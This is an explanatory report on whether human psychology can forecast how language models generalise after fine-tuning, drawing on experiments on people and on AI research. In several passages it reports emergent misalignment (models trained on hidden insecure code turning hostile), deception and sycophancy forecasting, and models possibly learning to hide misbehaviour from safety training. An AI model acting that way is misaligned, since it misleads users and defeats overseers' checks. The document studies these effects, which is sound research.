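# Whether human psychology predicts how language models generalise

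## The question, and how language models learn

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, which learn mostly from text that people wrote. Some researchers infer that the models pick up human ways of drawing conclusions along with human language. If so, what psychologists know about how people learn and develop character and morals could help forecast what a model will do after developers train it on something new. The question is whether such forecasts come true. This is narrower than asking whether chatbots seem human, because a model could pass for a person in every conversation and still change under training in ways that a person would not.

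Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) defend the comparison with people in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay on the research blog of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They distinguish three pictures of an AI assistant: a rigid program that matches inputs to its training data, an alien creature whose goals nobody can make out, and something like a digital human. They lean towards the digital human, though they grant that it seems the least intuitive of the three, since the networks are built unlike brains and their training resembles neither evolution nor human learning. They suggest that developers reason about the effects of training somewhat as parents, teachers and developmental psychologists reason about children. Judging that advice requires knowing what happens to a model in training.

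### From raw text to an assistant

A model's behaviour depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, gives most of them their values. The network receives the opening of some document, perhaps a news article or a forum thread, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). An optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, then nudges them in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. This goes on through a huge corpus. In symbols, pre-training lowers the sum over all positions t of

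−log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

where x_t is the token at position t and p is the probability that the network gave it on the strength of the tokens before. A confident wrong guess adds a great deal to the sum and a confident right one adds almost nothing.

Most companies don't publish the details of how they train their models, but the Allen Institute for AI does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the training of its open family of models stage by stage. The developers pre-trained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then trained them on another 100 billion chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then briefly on long documents.

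A model that has had only pre-training is called a base model. It continues text and has no settled habit of answering questions. Marks and colleagues point out that predicting text well requires a lot of ability. To continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs some grasp of long multiplication. To continue a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference while David secretly wants the same job, it has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Much of the psychological case rests on this ability to write characters, or personas.

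Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the same parameters until the assistant's turns are closer to what they want. Olmo 3 Think, a version that writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through three such steps. It first learned to imitate worked examples, about 2.3 million of them for the smaller model according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026). It then learned from about 200,000 pairs of answers, one better than the other, to make answers like the better one more probable. In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model produced its own answers, a program or another model scored them, and training raised the probability of those that scored well.

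Post-training is much smaller than pre-training. Ettinger and colleagues report that their larger model took about 47 days to complete the base stages on a cluster of 1,024 processors, and about nine more for post-training, including repeated runs to find good settings. The base corpus makes up most of the training data. But the model was not trained only on human writing, since two other language models wrote the reasoning in the 2.3 million worked examples. The developers also deliberately included instructions and reasoning traces in the 100-billion-token stage, so even the base model had already been trained on some of the material used in post-training.

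Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, which changes its parameters. Developers use it in post-training, and experimenters use it to train a finished assistant on something unusual and see what else changes. The sets can be tiny. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), discussed below, mostly used 1,000 examples and went through them three times. That can be enough to produce emergent misalignment, which is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples.

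In-context learning does not change a model's parameters. Instead, the model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt. In a case from 2021 that Marks and colleagues recall, researchers made a base model into a rudimentary assistant by placing fourteen earlier conversations, in which an assistant had behaved helpfully, before the user's request. Removing those conversations leaves the base model exactly as it was. Fine-tuning on them would have changed the model lastingly, and perhaps in a different way, so a human-like result from a prompt does not show that training would produce one.

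### Red apples and green pears

Suppose someone trains a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into kinds, on red apples and green pears until it gets every picture right. It may have learned to distinguish them by shape or by colour, and its perfect score is consistent with both. More pictures of red apples and green pears would not show which one it uses, but a picture of a green apple would, because the classifier will label it "apple" if it uses shape and "pear" if it uses colour.

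Any finite set of examples fits many rules, and those rules give different answers for cases outside the set. A trained model's generalisation is how it behaves on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Because the examples alone don't determine which rule a model learns, its generalisation also depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one solution among several that fit its data equally well. An inductive bias can be described as a prior, which specifies how plausible each possible rule is to the learner before it sees the new examples.

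Bayes' rule shows how a prior and the data combine:

P(h|D) ∝ P(D|h) P(h)

Here h is a hypothesis, a candidate rule such as "round fruits are apples", and D is the data, here the labels on the training pictures. P(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis. P(D|h), the likelihood, is the probability of getting those labels if the hypothesis were true. P(h|D), the posterior, is the probability of the hypothesis given the data. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing each product P(D|h)P(h) by the sum of the products for all the hypotheses gives probabilities that add up to one.

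Suppose a learner starts with a probability of 0.7 on the shape rule and 0.3 on the colour rule, and one label in twenty is wrong. On red apples and green pears, both rules give every label the same likelihood, so the posterior stays equal to the prior however many pictures the learner sees. A green apple labelled "apple" changes this, because the label has probability 0.95 under the shape rule and 0.05 under the colour rule. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.665 and 0.015, so the shape rule's posterior probability rises to about 0.98.

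A neural network can behave as if it had a certain prior without carrying out this sum or storing the prior anywhere. *Bayes in the Age of Intelligent Machines* (Griffiths, Zhu and colleagues) argues that Bayesian models and neural networks belong to different levels of analysis and complement each other. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths) measures such priors by chaining a model's inferences, so that each answer shapes the next question. Psychologists had already used this method on people, so it makes sense to ask whether a person's prior and a model's prior agree.

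*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) examined which kinds of curve models favour when they infer a mathematical function from examples in the prompt. The models leaned towards rougher functions than people expect, and further training, by examples or by reward, could shift this preference. Curves are far removed from character or morals, but the result is enough to show that a system that learns from human text need not share all human priors.

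The better version of the psychological argument starts with the sources of inductive bias. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) lists network design, the optimiser and the initialisation (the parameter values from which training starts). Fine-tuning starts from the values produced by earlier training, so whatever a model absorbed from human text is part of its inductive bias for everything it learns next. This gives some reason to expect human psychology to predict how the model generalises. Experiments are needed to determine how much of the bias comes from that text and how much comes from network design and optimisation, which have no obvious human counterpart.

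### What counts as a prediction

This report uses "predicts" in a strict sense. A forecaster must give an answer before the result is known, and the forecasts must be more accurate than those of a simple rival method. An explanation found afterwards does not count, however natural it sounds.

Everyday psychology can explain nearly any outcome after the fact. Suppose developers fine-tune an assistant to answer refund requests curtly. If it becomes curt about everything, we can say that people's habits become part of their character. If it stays warm everywhere else, we can say that people recognise a workplace rule when they meet one. Both explanations are true of people, but the developers could not have used them to predict which outcome they would get.

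The simple rival prediction matters just as much, because simple predictions are often hard to beat. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested whether language models can forecast how training runs will progress. Across the study's data sources, no forecaster did better than assuming that the latest score would stay the same. The models predicted gains even where the score never changed again.

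Chen and colleagues apply this standard to fine-tuning. They assembled over 5,000 forecasting questions, each about a model, a fine-tuning dataset and a kind of misbehaviour such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster must give the probability that fine-tuning on the dataset will make the misbehaviour significantly more common, by a margin larger than the model's usual drift after harmless training. They held back the five most capable models and a group of datasets for the test, which left 426 cases where both the model and the dataset were new. The misbehaviour increased in 95 of them, so a forecaster who always answered "no" would be right about 78 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the cases.

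They therefore score forecasts in other ways. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. A forecaster who knew only the overall rate and answered 22 per cent every time would score about 0.17. A second measure, AUROC, is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the misbehaviour increased than to a randomly chosen case where it did not. Guessing scores 0.5.

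Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 on AUROC when the researchers simply asked them for a forecast. These models had presumably been trained on a great deal of psychology, and it did not help them much, although the study did not test psychological reasoning as such. The best system scored 0.801, with a Brier score of 0.134. It uses a language model to inspect the training data and rate how strongly and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour. A small statistical model then combines those ratings with how often the misbehaviour appeared in earlier training runs and how prone the model being fine-tuned was to it beforehand. Such forecasting is therefore possible, at least for fine-tuning on 1,000 examples and for misbehaviour measured by multiple-choice questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not extend to open-ended conversation.

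A forecast based on human psychology should at least be more accurate than always answering "no" when asked whether a misbehaviour will appear. It should also be more accurate than two forecasts that require no view about human nature: one based on how often each misbehaviour has appeared before, and one based on what the same data did to weaker models.

### Why developers want forecasts

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so its behaviour on unfamiliar requests depends on how it generalises. They usually train a model, audit it and then fix the problems they find. Chen and colleagues call this slow and expensive. Their more serious concern is that repeated rounds of safety training can fit a model to the particular tests that exposed its failures, and may even teach it to hide misbehaviour instead of stopping it. If developers could predict well how a model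 would generalise, they could change the data before training a bad model.

No established theory supplies such forecasts. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* describes choosing a training method or network design for a given dataset as largely trial and error, with principled approaches so far demonstrated in toy settings. Psychology is appealing partly because it already exists. If people are a good guide to models, a developer can ask what a batch of training data would do to a person who learned from it, and have a useful answer in an afternoon. If people are a poor guide, the answers will sound just as sensible, and the developer may feel safest about unfamiliar situations that nobody has checked.

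## Three ways to draw a prediction from human psychology

A developer can use human psychology to predict the results of a training run in at least three ways. In learner-based prediction, the developer imagines a person in the model's place and asks how they would change if they had to behave the way the model is trained to behave thousands of times. In observer-based prediction, the developer imagines a person observing that behaviour and asks what sort of character they would infer from it, and what else they would expect that character to do. In prediction from co-occurrence, the developer asks only which behaviours appear together in human writing. This method involves psychology only because people wrote the text, and its predictions could be correct even for a model that learns nothing like a person.

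The three are easy to confuse. Marks and colleagues ask almost exactly the observer-based question: what sort of character would produce a training example's output in reply to its input? They predict that training will make the Assistant (the persona whose turns the model writes) more like that character. But when they explain why training on insecure code could make an assistant hostile, they say that a person who writes insecure code is more likely to be hostile. That is a claim about which behaviours occur together in people, and someone could check it by counting, without any theory of how people judge character. Neither claim implies that the model changes the way a programmer would after a month of writing bad code.

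### What acting a certain way does to people

Learner-based forecasts rest on experiments in which psychologists got people to do something and then recorded what they did or thought afterwards. In 1973 Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett published one about nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens. Some of the children agreed to draw for a certificate. Others drew without knowing of any prize and got the same certificate as a surprise, and the rest got nothing. A week or two later, the children could use the pens again with no prize on offer. Observers found that those who had drawn for the certificate now spent about 9 per cent of their time drawing, compared with about 17 per cent for those who had got nothing and 18 per cent for those who had got a surprise certificate.

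Psychologists call this overjustification. A child who draws for a prize already has a sufficient reason to draw, and so has less reason to conclude that drawing is fun. Receiving a prize did not in itself reduce interest, since the children who got one unexpectedly kept theirs.

Later work mostly supports the effect, within limits. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan pooled 128 experiments in 1999 and found that expected tangible rewards reduced how much people later chose to do the task without a reward. Praise tended to increase it, at least among students. Judy Cameron and David Pierce reviewed much of the same literature in 1994 and thought the harm was limited, arising mainly when people were rewarded simply for doing the task. All of these experiments were done before psychologists routinely registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, so the average effect may be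 inflated. Even so, overjustification has better support than the other human effects that a learner-based forecaster might use.

One of those is forced compliance, which concerns acts that go against what a person believes. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had Stanford students spend an hour loading spools onto a tray and turning pegs. They then paid some of the students either one dollar or twenty to tell the next participant, who was secretly working for the experimenters, that the tasks had been fun. A control group told nobody anything. Afterwards, an interviewer who did not know which group a student belonged to asked how enjoyable the tasks had been, on a scale from −5 to +5. The control group averaged −0.45, the twenty-dollar group −0.05, and the one-dollar group +1.35.

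Festinger's explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding thoughts that do not fit together. He and Carlsmith treat its size as a function of

D / (D + C)

where D is the sum of the thoughts that clash with what the person did, and C is the sum of the thoughts that fit with it, such as the thought of the money. Suppose the clash has a weight of 4. If a dollar has a weight of 1, the ratio is 0.8, and if twenty dollars have a weight of 12, it is 0.25. (The weights are invented, since the experiment did not measure them.) Students can reduce the discomfort by deciding that the tasks were not so bad, and those with a poor excuse for lying have more discomfort to reduce. On this account people come to believe what they say when the pressure on them was only just enough to make them say it.

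Festinger and Carlsmith's evidence was thin, with only 20 students in each group after they dropped 11, seven of them from the one-dollar condition. Some of the 11 had refused the job or told the other participant the truth. People who defy an instruction may well be the least likely to change their minds, so leaving them out can exaggerate the effect.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested a later version of the idea with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories. They varied choice instead of pay. Students wrote in favour of a policy that most of them opposed, usually higher tuition fees. The experimenters stressed to one group that they were free to refuse, and simply told another group to write. The first group felt much freer, but their support for the policy rose by 1.00 point on a nine-point scale,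 compared with 0.97 in the second group, a negligible difference. Among students who wrote about something neutral, support rose by 0.47.

So arguing for the policy shifted people's views a little, and having an excuse did not prevent the shift. This fits an explanation Festinger and Carlsmith mention from earlier work, that people who have to think up arguments persuade themselves. The replication did not repeat the 1959 payment design, so it cannot refute that result, but it still gives a forecaster reason to be unsure whether an excuse affects how people change.

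Moral licensing is the idea that a good act leaves people feeling freer to do something dubious. Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, asked Princeton students to mark five sexist statements right or wrong. One group saw statements about "most women", which were easy to reject, while another saw statements about "some women" and rejected fewer of them. Everyone then read about a job negotiating contracts for a cement company and said whether it suited a man or a woman better. Men who had rejected the "most women" statements favoured a man more strongly, scoring 5.1 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral, against 4.4 in the "some women" group and 4.6 in a group that saw no statements. Women's answers did not differ between groups. Monin and Miller also had 39 men rate how ambiguous the statements were without accepting or rejecting them, and found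 that reading them had no effect on answers about the job.

In their second experiment, the good act was choosing a woman or a black applicant for an earlier job. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated the experiment online with 932 Americans. The effect was close to zero when the later choice concerned ethnicity, and was reversed when it concerned gender, by 0.38 to 0.50 standard deviations. Chambers (2024), in *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, published a reviewer's suggestion that the first choice may have changed its meaning, because participants twenty years ago may have felt that they chose the applicant despite her race or sex, while participants today may feel that they chose her because of it.

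The other evidence is also mixed. *An open review of Many Labs 3* reports that this project, which reran published studies in many laboratories, did find the effect, with no sign that it was limited to men. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports three failures to reproduce a different licensing study, the largest with 940 people. The effect may depend on being observed, as the title of a 2025 meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, suggests. Anyone who predicts from human psychology that a model will misbehave after a good act is relying on an effect that may barely exist in people.

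### What an onlooker concludes

Observer-based prediction draws on a separate literature about how people judge strangers. In a 2015 review, Eric Uhlmann, David Pizarro and Daniel Diermeier argued that people who judge an act are often trying to work out what sort of person did it. The weight they give the act then depends on how much it reveals about that person, which may not match how much harm it does. In one experiment behind this view, participants compared a man who beat his girlfriend with a man who beat her cat. They thought beating the girlfriend was the worse act, but that the man who beat the cat had the worse character. In another, participants thought worse of a man who pocketed a lost wallet immediately than of one who did so after long thought, and better of a man who handed it in immediately than of one who had to think about it.

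If models generalise by this sort of inference, training on a few acts that reveal character could change an assistant more than training on many harmful acts that reveal little. Details with no bearing on the harm, such as whether the assistant hesitates, would also matter. The participants in these experiments judged strangers from a few lines of text, so their position was at least closer to a language model's than that of a child drawing with a felt-tip pen.

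A forecaster who asks what an observer would infer still has to decide which observer to imagine. In a 1967 study by Edward Jones and Victor Harris, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. Even when readers knew the writers had been assigned a side, they rated those who wrote pro-Castro essays as more favourable to him. Psychologists have found the same thing many times since. A strictly logical observer would not treat an act done under orders as evidence about the person, but real observers partly do, so the two can lead to different forecasts from the same training data.

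The roles of learner and observer also overlap. Daryl Bem argued in 1967 that people partly learn their own attitudes by noticing what they do, much as a stranger would. He described the spools-and-pegs experiment to outsiders, who guessed that the student paid one dollar to lie liked the tasks more than the one paid twenty. If Bem was right, many human learning effects occur because people draw the same inferences about themselves that an observer would, so the learner and observer forecasts will often agree.

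### What goes together in writing

A co-occurrence forecast needs a large sample of text and a way to recognise two behaviours in it. The quantity of interest is

P(B | A) / P(B)

which is how often behaviour B appears in documents that contain behaviour A, divided by how often B appears overall. Suppose one document in 1,000 contains a threat, but one in 50 does among documents that contain hidden malicious code. The ratio is 20, and the forecast is that training a model to write such code will make threats more likely too. This assumes that when fine-tuning raises the probability of one behaviour, it also raises the probability of whatever usually comes with it in the pre-training text.

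The ratio does not account for who does what. When a news report about a fraud quotes a prosecutor condemning it, fraud and condemnation co-occur, although few fraudsters condemn fraud. An onlooker who reads the report attributes the fraud and the condemnation to different people. A forecaster could count only what a single author or character does, but that makes the count more like character judgement, and with enough refinement the two forecasts may be impossible to tell apart.

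The learner-based forecast is easier to separate from the other two. Marks and colleagues mention a model that, after training on archaic bird names, gave the number of US states as 38. Old bird names and the 38-state count appear in the same nineteenth-century books, so an onlooker might well take the writer for a Victorian. But a person who memorised the old names would still believe there are fifty states.

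### Insecure code, seen three ways

Suppose developers fine-tune an assistant on programming requests, and in every example it returns insecure code without telling the user.

A junior programmer in that position would probably become less careful, or less bothered by security holes in general. On the dissonance account, they would also look for a justification, such as that users ought to check their own code or that everyone does it, because nobody has given them one. That might make them more willing to mislead people in other parts of the job. But people keep work apart from the rest of their lives, and it would be surprising if some weeks of this left the programmer wishing harm on humanity. The learner-based forecast is that the behaviour would spread moderately, mostly to similar conduct.

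An onlooker sees one security hole after another, each hidden from the person it will harm. Incompetence could explain some of them, but it becomes less plausible as the holes keep appearing. If the onlooker attributes them to malice, the observer-based forecast is malice in any conversation, including ones unrelated to code.

In human writing, deliberately flawed code appears alongside malware, hacking forum posts, accounts of sabotage, threats and boasts. Based on co-occurrence, we would expect a model trained on such code to produce more of these. It might also produce more security advice, because people often publish vulnerable code to explain how to fix it.

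On all three forecasts, dishonesty spreads beyond code. Models trained this way reportedly express a wish to harm humans, which goes further than the comparison with a programmer would suggest. But this is a difference of degree, and someone who believed firmly in slippery slopes could have forecast it. Marks and colleagues report that the broad change disappears when the user asks for insecure code. This doesn't favour any one forecast either, because a programmer who writes flawed code for a security class is not harmed by it, an onlooker does not think worse of the programmer, and documents in which somebody asks for flawed code are likely to be teaching material.

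### Where the forecasts part

Pay, orders and a record of good conduct are more useful because they affect the forecasts differently. The table shows every forecast for one example of each. The co-occurrence entries are guesses because no one has counted the co-occurrences yet.

| Case | Learner-based forecast | Observer-based forecast | Co-occurrence forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good act for pay.** Developers train the assistant to help beginners patiently, and each prompt promises it a bonus. The test offers no bonus. | Less patient than before training (overjustification) | About as patient as before, since the bonus explains the patience | More businesslike, with talk of prices and service |
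| **Bad act under orders.** Developers train the assistant to mislead customers because a manager insists. The test has no manager. | Little change on the classic dissonance account; some drift towards deceit on the 2024 evidence | More obedient; hardly more deceitful if the onlooker fully allows for the orders | More cover-ups, but also more guilt and exposure |
| **Good act, then an opportunity.** The assistant rejects a sexist remark and then ranks job applicants. | More biased than without the remark, if licensing is real | Less biased, since the rejection suggests good character | Less biased in most contexts; more biased after phrases such as "I'm not sexist, but" |

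Pay gives the clearest contrast, partly because overjustification is better supported. The test needs an assistant that already helps beginners willingly, as the children already liked drawing. Both the learner and the observer forecasts imply that paid practice will build less patience than unpaid practice, so comparing the two kinds of practice would do little to distinguish the forecasts. A fall in patience below its starting level would favour the learner forecast, because someone who helps for money may also be kind, and an observer who already thought them kind has no reason to change that view.

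Even here, a promise in a prompt may not act as a reward for a model. The reward in reinforcement learning is a score that the model need never see. The certificate affected the children because they knew about it and wanted it. If a promised bonus made no difference to an assistant, overjustification might be absent from models, or the experiment might have failed to reproduce what causes it.

Predictions about orders are less clear, because the learner-based and observer-based forecasts each come in two versions. If the model follows the classic dissonance account or reasons like a logical onlooker, a strict order should leave the assistant much as it was. The 2024 replication and the responses of real onlookers who read about Castro both suggest some drift towards deceit. Finding drift would therefore show that an order doesn't fully cancel an act's effect on the model, but not whether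 the model had changed like a participant or like a reader.

The learner and observer predictions for licensing are opposite, so it would be the best test if the effect were well established in people. If an assistant rejected a sexist remark and then ranked the applicants fairly, that would fit the observer prediction, but it would not show that models differ from people, because Xiao and colleagues' participants did not show licensing either. More bias after the rejection would also be hard to interpret, because many people write "I'm not sexist, but" just before something sexist, and a model could reproduce that sequence without any sense of moral credit. Moreover, putting a rejection in the prompt tests only what the assistant does next, while fine-tuning on thousands of rejections has no counterpart in Monin and Miller's experiments, where the good act was a single short task.

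### When every forecast comes true

Bayes' rule shows why agreement between the forecasts is so uninformative. Let L be the hypothesis that models change under training as people do, T the hypothesis that they follow co-occurrence in text, and R the result of an experiment. Then

P(L | R) / P(T | R) = [P(R | L) / P(R | T)] × [P(L) / P(T)]

Suppose someone initially thinks T is three times as likely as L, and both hypotheses give a probability of 0.9 that training on hidden security holes will make an assistant more dishonest elsewhere. If the assistant does become more dishonest, the fraction in the first bracket is 1, so T is still three times as likely as L. Ten more results of the same kind would not change this, just as more red apples and green pears could not show whether a classifier had learned shape or colour.

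Suppose the assistant in the pay case is less patient after training than before, and that this result had a probability of 0.6 under L and 0.1 under T. The first bracket is then 6, and L becomes twice as likely as T. These probabilities are invented, and real ones for the learner-based forecast could be no more reliable than the human experiment they are based on.

When all three methods make the same prediction, a developer who only wants to know whether to use a dataset can act on it without knowing which method is right. For example, if the comparisons with a programmer, an onlooker and a corpus all predict trouble from hidden security holes, the developer can remove those examples. The choice of method matters in practice when the data contain something that could excuse or reward the behaviour. Instructions are the most common excuse, and they appear in most of the dialogues that developers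 use to train assistants.

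## Whether learning from human text gives a model human-like priors

The argument that models pick up human ways of learning from human text has three premises:

1. Human text carries the regularities of human thought.
2. A network that predicts this text well has to model the thinking behind it.
3. The mechanisms it builds for this then govern how it learns from later training.

If all three are true, a fine-tuned model should tend to draw the same conclusions a person would from the same examples. But someone could accept the first two and reject the third. A novelist, for example, can write a convincing gambling addict without learning from her own losses the way an addict would.

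### What human text records

It is hard to deny a weak form of the claim that learning from human text gives a model human-like priors. People write down arguments, excuses, apologies and grudges, and a network that predicts their writing can learn which of these tend to follow which. *The Soul of the Writer*, an essay about GPT-4 and similar models, objects to calling such a network a mirror of the human soul, because people who write are not typical people. Models' answers to psychological tests also resemble those of people in rich Western countries more than those of people elsewhere. These are good objections to predicting a model's behaviour from that of people in general, but a forecaster could meet them by asking what a habitual writer from a rich Western country would do.

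A more serious problem is that people write down what they think far more often than how they came to think it. A child who loses interest in felt-tip pens after earning a certificate will rarely write about it. The psychologists who watched the child did, and a model has probably learned from their paper. But learning a description of the effect is different from being subject to it. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* (2023), an essay on an online forum about AI, similarly argues that models learn to predict logs of human thoughts, not the thoughts themselves. Text is therefore a better source for how people judge each other than for how they change, which favours observer-based forecasts over learner-based ones.

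### Whether good prediction needs human-like thinking

The same essay mainly disputes the inference that a model thinks like people because it can predict what they write. A programmer can often work out what a short Python program will print without translating it into machine instructions and executing them one by one, as the computer does. Similarly, a network might predict what a grieving widow will write next through machinery that has little in common with grief. The essay also gives little weight to shared mistakes as evidence of similar thinking. There are many ways to get a wrong answer, and a model may slip where an inattentive person does simply because the two are about equally good at the task.

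One commenter replied with a list of some fifteen studies that compare the internal activity of language models with recordings from human brains, and argued that together they show that models and brains represent meaning in similar ways. The essay's author answered that the studies show at most that models resemble the parts of the brain that process language. That seems a fair answer, since a forecast about honesty or cruelty concerns much more than language processing.

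Another commenter thought that models should be compared to people making snap judgements, and that models often make such judgements far better. The commenter proposed playing a partly predictable stream to a person as sound, feeding it to an untrained network as tokens, and checking whether both make the same errors on the part they haven't yet encountered. Matching errors would suggest that the two learn alike even without human text. If the errors differed, any likeness between people and chatbots would have to come from the text.

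Some evidence suggests that what a model knows in one area is not related to what it knows in another the way it is in people. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* describes a survey in which participants saw a question that a person or a model had got right or wrong, and guessed whether the same person or model would get a related question right. Across nearly 19,000 examples from 79 tasks, participants guessed well about people and much worse about models. The survey concerns competence, though, and a model with an odd mix of skills could still have a recognisable character.

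In another forum debate, about whether AI minds would be alien, a participant defended the likeness more boldly. Brains and language models, he argued, learn from basically the same data, with similar objectives, by methods that approximate Bayesian inference, and so they learn very similar internal functions. An opponent replied that this proves too much, because it would be equally true of an ideal predictor. Solomonoff induction is the standard example. It considers every computer program that could have produced its data and gives shorter programs a higher prior:

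P(h) ∝ 2^(−ℓ(h))

where ℓ(h) is the length of program h in bits. It then applies Bayes' rule exactly. Nobody could build such a thing, since it would need unlimited computation. But it could learn from human data, with the aim of predicting what comes next, and its inference would be perfect, so by the defender's argument it should think like us. The defender replied that it would end up recreating human minds in full detail among its programs. The opponent agreed, and took this as confirmation, because people don't predict their friends by running complete simulations of them.

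The opponent is more convincing here. Two learners with very different priors can agree about almost everything their data settle and still disagree about what the data leave open. How a model generalises after fine-tuning is one of the things left open, like whether the green apple is an "apple" or a "pear". The defender's stronger argument is that training one network on another's output tends to copy what the first one does, and human text is the output of brains. Real networks are also limited, and may have to use some of the same shortcuts as people. That could be true, but it is a claim about particular networks, and a general likeness between two kinds of predictor is not enough to establish it.

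### A model trained by aliens

*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* uses a thought experiment to show how much we assume when we call a model "human-like". Aliens train a language model, built like ours, on everything written on their own internet, and the question is whether it would think like the aliens or like our models. The essay leaves open the possibility that people, aliens and both models all think in much the same way.

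A model trained only on alien text would share some habits with ours. It would write a long computer program token by token without getting bored, and start each new session with no memory of the last one, because these habits come from how people build and run such systems. But a model trained on human text can usually predict how a person would respond to a moral dilemma, and the alien model could not, although the two might make the same predictions about chemistry. Training data also changes the procedures a network learns, so the same network can memorise random labels or find a useful rule in sensible ones.

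A forecaster wants to know how the two models would change after the same fine-tuning. Suppose that on the alien planet, those who hide flaws in their work are usually the kindest to strangers, and that developers on both planets fine-tune their models to write code with hidden security holes. If the text sets the prior, our model should become more hostile and theirs kinder. If the network design and the optimiser set it, both should change in the same way.

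A kinder alien model could simply have absorbed what goes together in alien writing, as a co-occurrence forecast would predict, so its kindness would not show that it learned as an alien learns. The thought experiment can separate the influence of text from that of engineering, and researchers can approximate it by altering a human corpus. But it cannot distinguish a model that judges like the people who wrote its training text from one that changes as they do.

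### Drives that a text predictor lacks

Inborn drives, as well as experience, shape how people learn. Children are born with hunger, curiosity, a wish to play and a brain that finds some things rewarding. If moral development depends heavily on these drives, a system trained only to predict text might learn all about morals and still develop quite differently from a child.

Viteri takes the opposite view in *Nature < Nurture for AIs*. He imagines an AI that has a human childhood in all the relevant ways, with a loving family and playmates, and argues that for a sufficiently capable AI this upbringing would matter more than being made of transistors and trained by an optimiser. He grants that base models seem pretty alien, but he thinks that only a fairly small range of minds work well, and that this limits their values as well as their concepts. For example, he expects that if a civilisation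 of octopuses invented language models, the octopuses would by then have reasonably human values, because they would have had to learn to cooperate on a huge scale.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the upbringing depends on the learner. A rock placed in a loving family would not have a human childhood, and neither would a chess program that wandered round the house until it found a board and then played itself for ten years. Most children play with other children because they want to. For an AI's childhood to be human-like, the AI would have to want this too, so somebody would have to give it a human-like drive.

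Byrnes's hunger example bears most directly on language models. A child says "I'm hungry" when the child is hungry, while a system that learns only to predict what it sees and hears will say it when someone in that situation would be likely to say it. Byrnes argued that if such a system had an internal hunger signal, it would learn to ignore the signal because it wouldn't help predict the scene. He also pointed to Nicaraguan Sign Language, a full language that arose among people who had no language to copy. Viteri thought that networks might also invent a language if they had to communicate in a shared environment, but he was describing a possible experiment.

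Viteri accepted that programmers have to build something into the AI, but he thought it could be minimal. For example, they could design the loop in which the AI acts and receives observations, without writing down what is right and wrong. This may be a reasonable research plan, but in proposing it he concedes that ordinary text prediction is not enough. His octopus argument doesn't help much with current models either. He left the link between cooperation and human values for a later essay, and he expects most of the pressure towards good values to come after AI systems have become able to destroy people.

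The objection that models lack human drives weakens learner-based forecasts most. Overjustification, for example, requires a learner that enjoys an activity and also wants a prize. A model can predict that a character will want the prize without wanting anything itself. Reinforcement learning adds a kind of reward, but developers choose what earns it, and their choice need not resemble hunger or play. An observer-based forecast requires only that the model has learned how people judge character, which people write about constantly.

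Another forum exchange was about whether parents are a useful precedent. One participant argued that children grow up to share their parents' values mostly because of genes, unplanned imitation and a similar environment, and very little because anyone understands how children generalise. He guessed that if someone paid parents to raise children who love the piano, perhaps 35 per cent of the children would come to love it, compared with 3 per cent otherwise. The other participant described a father whose son scowls while agreeing to clean his room. The father can predict that the boy will clean it now for snacks but won't when nobody can reward or punish him.

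The father has made the kind of forecast that AI developers want. He can read the scowl partly because he has the same sort of mind as his son. But if most children would turn out much like their parents anyway, parents' general success is weak evidence that such forecasts are good. That matters for the suggestion by Marks and colleagues that developers reason about training somewhat as parents do. Developers do have the advantage of controlling the reward, as the other participant noted.

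### What children know before they can talk

Infants also seem to start with knowledge. Luo, Li and Deng (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations of Growing AI Like a Child*, argue that language models lack core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, actions, number, space and social relations people have very early in life. They leave open whether people are born with it, but it develops too early to have come from language. Later abilities build on it. For example, a young child may think a row of coins contains more coins once somebody spreads them out, and has to correct this mistake before arithmetic makes much sense.

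Language models could acquire abilities that children develop late without those that children develop earlier. Luo and colleagues cite a benchmark that measures twelve abilities by adapting tests from developmental psychology for models that accept images. GPT-4o came close to human performance at understanding intentions, which children typically can't do before age six or seven. It failed badly at working out how a scene looks from someone else's position, which children can do as early as three. Larger models were no better at this than smaller ones.

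The paper's evidence is weaker than its argument. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer, much more capable models might pass. The paper also states that models generally did much better on simple abilities than on complex ones. This is presumably a slip, since it contradicts both this example and the paper's thesis. Luo and colleagues think the deficit is not built into the architecture, and propose to remedy it with large amounts of synthetic training data.

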